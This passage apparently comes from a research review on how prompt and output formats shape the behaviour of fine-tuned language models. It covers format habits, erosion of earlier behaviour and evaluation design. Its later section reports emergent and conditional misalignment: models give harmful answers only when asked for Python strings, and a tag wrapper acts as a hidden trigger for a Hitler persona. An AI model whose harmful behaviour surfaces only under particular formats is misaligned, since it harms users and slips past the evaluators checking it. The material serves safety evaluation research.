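| Use reinforcement learning | How to check the training formats | A scoring program and a model that sometimes succeeds | Mixed, with failures in the training syntax itself |
| Add in-context inferences | Which inferences may matter later | A model that can make them from its prompt | None for output formats |
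| Convert each request to the training format | The format of each new request | A conversion program or model | Avoids the need for transfer |

Converting instructions to the layout used in training is the oldest of these ideas and can work very well. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model on instructions in one layout and tested it on four collections with other layouts. On average, 4.6% of its answers exactly matched the reference. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the test instructions in the training layout, the share rose to 36.3%. Simple handwritten rules raised it to 34.3%, so most of the benefit didn't require a powerful model.

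That experiment changed the form of requests, but many output formats are even simpler to convert. If a developer knows that an answer belongs in `<reply>` tags, a short program can add them to the model's one-word answer, so the model needs no training. This doesn't help when the model has to work out which format applies.

Changing the training method can protect formats that a model already handles. ProMoT does this by first putting the training format into a removable soft prompt, then changing the weights. Alternating supervised and reinforcement training preserved some accuracy in a new tool syntax, but the model was still less accurate than the untrained one. Neither method teaches the model a general rule for adopting a format from a document.

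Varied data could teach such a rule, but only if it varies the part of the format that will change later. Jang and colleagues' models gave new facts after a colon only if they had earlier practised giving facts that way. Bennett and colleagues' training data varied the keys much more than the notations. Based on the Sokoban results, adding dozens of invented notations might help, because a model could no longer get a low loss by memorising a few familiar ones. If the fine-tuned in-context and retrieval systems still failed on XML after that, a lack of variety would no longer be a good explanation.

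## What does failure on a new format say about what a model has learned?

A model that fails on a new format may still have learned the right answer, and may even be able to write the format. The score is the same whatever the cause of the failure, so researchers need further tests to find it.

### Four explanations for the same failure

Suppose a developer teaches a model some facts about countries, then gives it a prompt that calls for answers in `<reply>` tags, and the model fails. There are at least four possible explanations:

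- The model never learned the facts.
- It learned them but can't retrieve them from this form, like the capitals that Jang and colleagues' model could give in a list entry only after they swapped its context state.
- It didn't recognise that the prompt called for tags.
- It recognised the request, but a habit from training overrode it.

Three tests can tell these apart. This table gives the result that each explanation predicts:

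| Explanation | Ask for the fact in the training format | Start the answer with `<reply>` and let the model finish | Explicitly ask for the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact not learned | Wrong fact | Wrong fact | Wrong fact |
| Fact learned but not retrievable from this form | Right fact | Wrong fact | Wrong fact |
| Request for tags not recognised | Right fact | Right fact | Right fact, in tags |
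| Habit overrides the request | Right fact | Right fact | Right fact, without tags |

Asking in the training format shows whether the model lacks the fact or one of the other three explanations applies. Supplying the tag tests only retrieval, and an explicit request shows whether the model failed to recognise the format or was following a habit.

Real results will be harder to interpret, because a model can have several of these problems at once and a strong habit may continue even after the tag. Running the same tests before training shows whether training caused the problem.

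Bennett and colleagues' format scores can't distinguish between the last two explanations. Their fine-tuned in-context system may not have inferred that the XML document set the format, or it may have inferred this and still used its training formats. Explicitly requesting `<reply>` tags would help show which happened.

### Habits that hide what a model knows

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, fine-tuned models on 50,000 worked mathematics solutions, most of which put the final answer in a box. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with an instruction to return only A, B, C or D. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

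| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that broke the letter-only instruction | 11.4% | 63.7% |
| Answers containing a box | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| Answers longer than 200 characters | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Probability that the answer starts with A, B, C or D | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers, including letters found inside longer replies | 69.4% | 68.1% |

A strict scoring program would show a large drop, but the model still chose the right option almost as often. The boxes and long solutions suggest a habit from the mathematics training. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell further, from 54.5% to 47.9%, so a habit may not explain all of its decline.

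The probability of starting with a letter is useful because it can still change after the failure rate has nearly reached 100%. Qwen2.5-1.5B already broke the instruction in 99.9% of answers, so a learning rate five times higher could hardly raise that figure, but it lowered the probability from 0.20 to 0.12.

*InstructReplay* found a similar problem after training on short factual answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers to general instructions, the average drop in score on five benchmarks fell from 28.1 to 2.4 points. The models learned the new facts about as well as without the penalty.

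The layout of a prompt can also trigger an unintended habit. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such habits in Tülu 3 to its training data. The answers in one mathematics dataset often called a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. In that dataset, 23% of the problems used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell, because it often invented wrong results for the library's calculations.

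In another test, they rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which usually ask for a very short answer. The rewritten questions didn't ask for short answers, but Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B's answers hardly changed in length or accuracy, so the rewriting probably hadn't made the questions harder.

Habits learned in training can make a model deny facts it may well have learned. Tülu 3's training data include about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that correct it. When a question had the same form but a true premise, the trained model could deny that too, as it did with Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. These false denials became less common when Murray and colleagues trained further models with either fewer of these examples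 or added examples that accept true premises.

A failure can also come from losing the training format itself, as in the tool-calling model that scored zero only in its training syntax.

### Why separate formats protect earlier behaviour

If training in one format creates a habit there, using a different format for later training might protect what the model already does. Ren and colleagues tested this in two stages, starting from models with no instruction tuning:

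1. They trained each model to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, using either the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" or the labels "Problem:" and "Result:".
2. They then trained it on GSM8K mathematics problems, using either the same labels or the other pair.

After the first stage, every model gave a single letter at least 99.9% of the time with its original labels. This is how often it still did so after the mathematics training:

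| Labels used in the first stage | Model | Mathematics with the same labels | Mathematics with the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question/Answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Question/Answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.8% | 99.5% |
| Question/Answer | Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| Problem/Result | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| Problem/Result | Llama-3.2-3B | 82.4% | 99.3% |
| Problem/Result | Qwen3-4B | 88.4% | 96.1% |

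Using separate labels for mathematics training preserved the old behaviour under the original labels in every case, but not under the mathematics labels. Qwen3-4B learned to answer with letters under "Question:" and "Answer:", and at first it also did so under "Problem:" and "Result:". After mathematics training with the second pair, it gave a letter under those labels only 13.3% of the time. Its MMLU accuracy was 23.8% under those labels, compared with 70.7% under the original ones. An evaluator who used only the "Problem:" layout could wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten most of what it knew.

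Ren and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how training on one token, *u*, affects the probability of an earlier answer token, *o*. Its simpler term is

change in log P(o) ≈ η × (g_o · g_u) × (h_o · h_u)

where η is the learning rate and *h* is the model's internal state just before the token. The vector *g* is the error signal. It has an entry for each token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 − P for the correct token and −P for every other token, where P is the probability that the model gives to that token.

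In an invented example, the right answer to a multiple-choice question is "B", and the model gives a 1% probability to starting with "To", as in "To solve this". The entry for "To" in *g_o* is then −0.01. In a mathematics example whose solution starts with "To", the model gives that word a probability of 40%, so its entry in *g_u* is 0.6. The product of the two entries is −0.006, and since the internal states are usually similar, training on the mathematics example slightly lowers the probability of "B". Over thousands of such steps, the model can gradually switch from answering with letters to writing worked solutions, which Ren and colleagues call erosion.

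Because erosion comes from many small effects, removing the most extreme updates doesn't reliably prevent it. The researchers measured each update by the squared length of *g*, which can't exceed 2. In the experiment with 50,000 solutions, Qwen3-4B broke the letter-only instruction in 63.7% of its answers when they ignored no training tokens, 65.4% when they ignored those above 1.8, and 55.1% when they ignored those above 1.5. The same thresholds helped Llama-3.2-3B somewhat more.

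New labels make the error signals overlap less and the internal states less similar, so each mathematics example has less effect on the old behaviour. The same formula covers helpful effects, where the product of the error signals is positive. A format change that protects old behaviour should therefore also limit how much useful learning carries over.

In this experiment, the model wrote out solutions largely under the training labels only, but its improvement in mathematics carried over to a different pair. After training with "Problem:" and "Result:", Qwen3-4B solved 67.1% of GSM8K problems under those labels and 67.6% under "Question:" and "Answer:", up from 22% under each pair. Because the two versions of each problem differed only in their labels, the model's internal states were probably similar enough for the skill to transfer. The labels are also mainly part of the prompt, so the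 results don't show how well mathematics would transfer to a new output wrapper.

Separation worked less well in models that had already been instruction-tuned. In the experiment with 50,000 solutions, using the other labels reduced the share of answers that broke the letter-only instruction from 63.7% to 31.5% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 99.9% to 99.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Instruction-tuned models have already seen many layouts, so a developer may not know which ones the model's existing behaviour depends on.

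### Chess in two layouts

Experiments with GPT-3.5 in the winter of 2023–24 suggested that fine-tuning may not remove the effect of a prompt's layout. The model had to choose the next move in a chess game. Some prompts gave the game so far as one block of standard notation, while others put each move in a separate chat message, alternating between user and assistant.

Among the prompts that almost always produced valid notation, the rate of illegal moves before fine-tuning ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. Fine-tuning made the models trained on single-block prompts behave very similarly, despite their different instructions. The models trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves and agreed less with one another. The difference in quality between the two groups' legal moves was less clear.

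These results are consistent with a model having a skill it can't fully use with some layouts. The original write-up also argued that fine-tuning in one format can't establish the best performance a model could reach in another. Readers objected that this was too broad a conclusion to draw from one model and one task. More training, or a method that changed more of the weights, might have closed the gap. GPT-3.5 had also probably seen a lot of chess in the standard notation, which would make the other layout unusually hard for it.

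In a later experiment, the same researcher fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to classify 256 tweets as positive or negative, using one of four pairs of labels. All four versions worked when the researcher translated the task into French. When a new instruction asked for the opposite of the model's evaluation, the models trained with "Positive" and "Negative", or with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, sometimes succeeded. Those trained with "Horizontal" and "Vertical", or with 0 for positive and 1 for negative, never did. All four versions could learn the training task, so success there did not predict which ones would follow the new instruction. The test was small, with three training runs for each pair of labels.

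### Harmful traits that appear in some formats

Format can also determine whether a test detects a harmful trait. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully on a wide range of subjects. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that in the original 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

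To see whether harmless data removes the trait, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python string |
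|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers even when asked for a Python string, so the format alone doesn't explain the result. But the prompt also told the model to fill in a template and contained the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", as in the training data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the output format from that of a familiar request.

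Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code, rather than mixing the two, removed most of the misalignment in both formats. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate with the ordinary prompt. Results also varied between models. After training on data in which users asked for the insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with a matching prompt, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

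A wrapper much like `<reply>` tags can also be the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer between START and END tags. When they asked the trained models for their name with the same instruction, 31% of the answers were "Hitler". They found no unusual behaviour without that instruction.

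In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data instead. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, while trying to keep the content the same. Advice-style training data produced more misalignment on ordinary questions than code-style data, and changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

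They also compared the changes in internal activations that accompanied misaligned answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, these changes were more similar after training on two different subjects in a conversational format (cosine similarity 0.80) than after training on the same medical content as advice and as code (0.46).

Something other than format may explain part of the difference between datasets. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, but attributed this to how the researchers had generated the advice. Li and colleagues' rewriting is a better test of format because it starts from the same content, though turning advice into a function can change more than its layout.

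*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that making the standard test prompts longer substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in two Qwen models. The Python instruction also lengthens the prompt, so some of its effect might come from length. A fair control would be an equally long instruction asking for a format unrelated to code.

### Choosing formats for an evaluation

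More samples in one format can't rule out a trait in another. Suppose an evaluator collects 800 ordinary chat answers and finds none that are misaligned. If the answers are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the misalignment rate in that format is below about 3/800, or 0.4%. Finding none in 8,000 answers would lower that limit to 0.04%, but the rate for Python strings could still be 22%.

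It is therefore better to divide the samples among several formats, including those in which the training data showed the trait and some in which it didn't. The same applies to traits that developers want. If they train a model to refuse dangerous requests in chat, they should also test whether it refuses those requests when the answer has to be code, JSON or a tool call.

Each format needs to be tested with several wordings, because small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of their test questions, and the average harmfulness scores for a question typically varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A difference between one chat prompt and one Python prompt could therefore have little to do with the format.

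Evaluators often don't know which formats might matter, since they may not have seen the training data. They can search for these formats automatically. Murray and colleagues' SURF tool generates prompts with different combinations of features, then tries more of the features that produced unwanted behaviour. It needs only the model's answers, so outside evaluators can use it.

Evaluators with access to the model's activations may be able to narrow the search further. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with a prompt that explicitly asked for a bad behaviour, which was meant to make the behaviour less likely when the prompt was absent. Other prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they produced internal states similar to those from the training prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity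 between the prompts' text, but using it requires knowing or guessing the training prompt.
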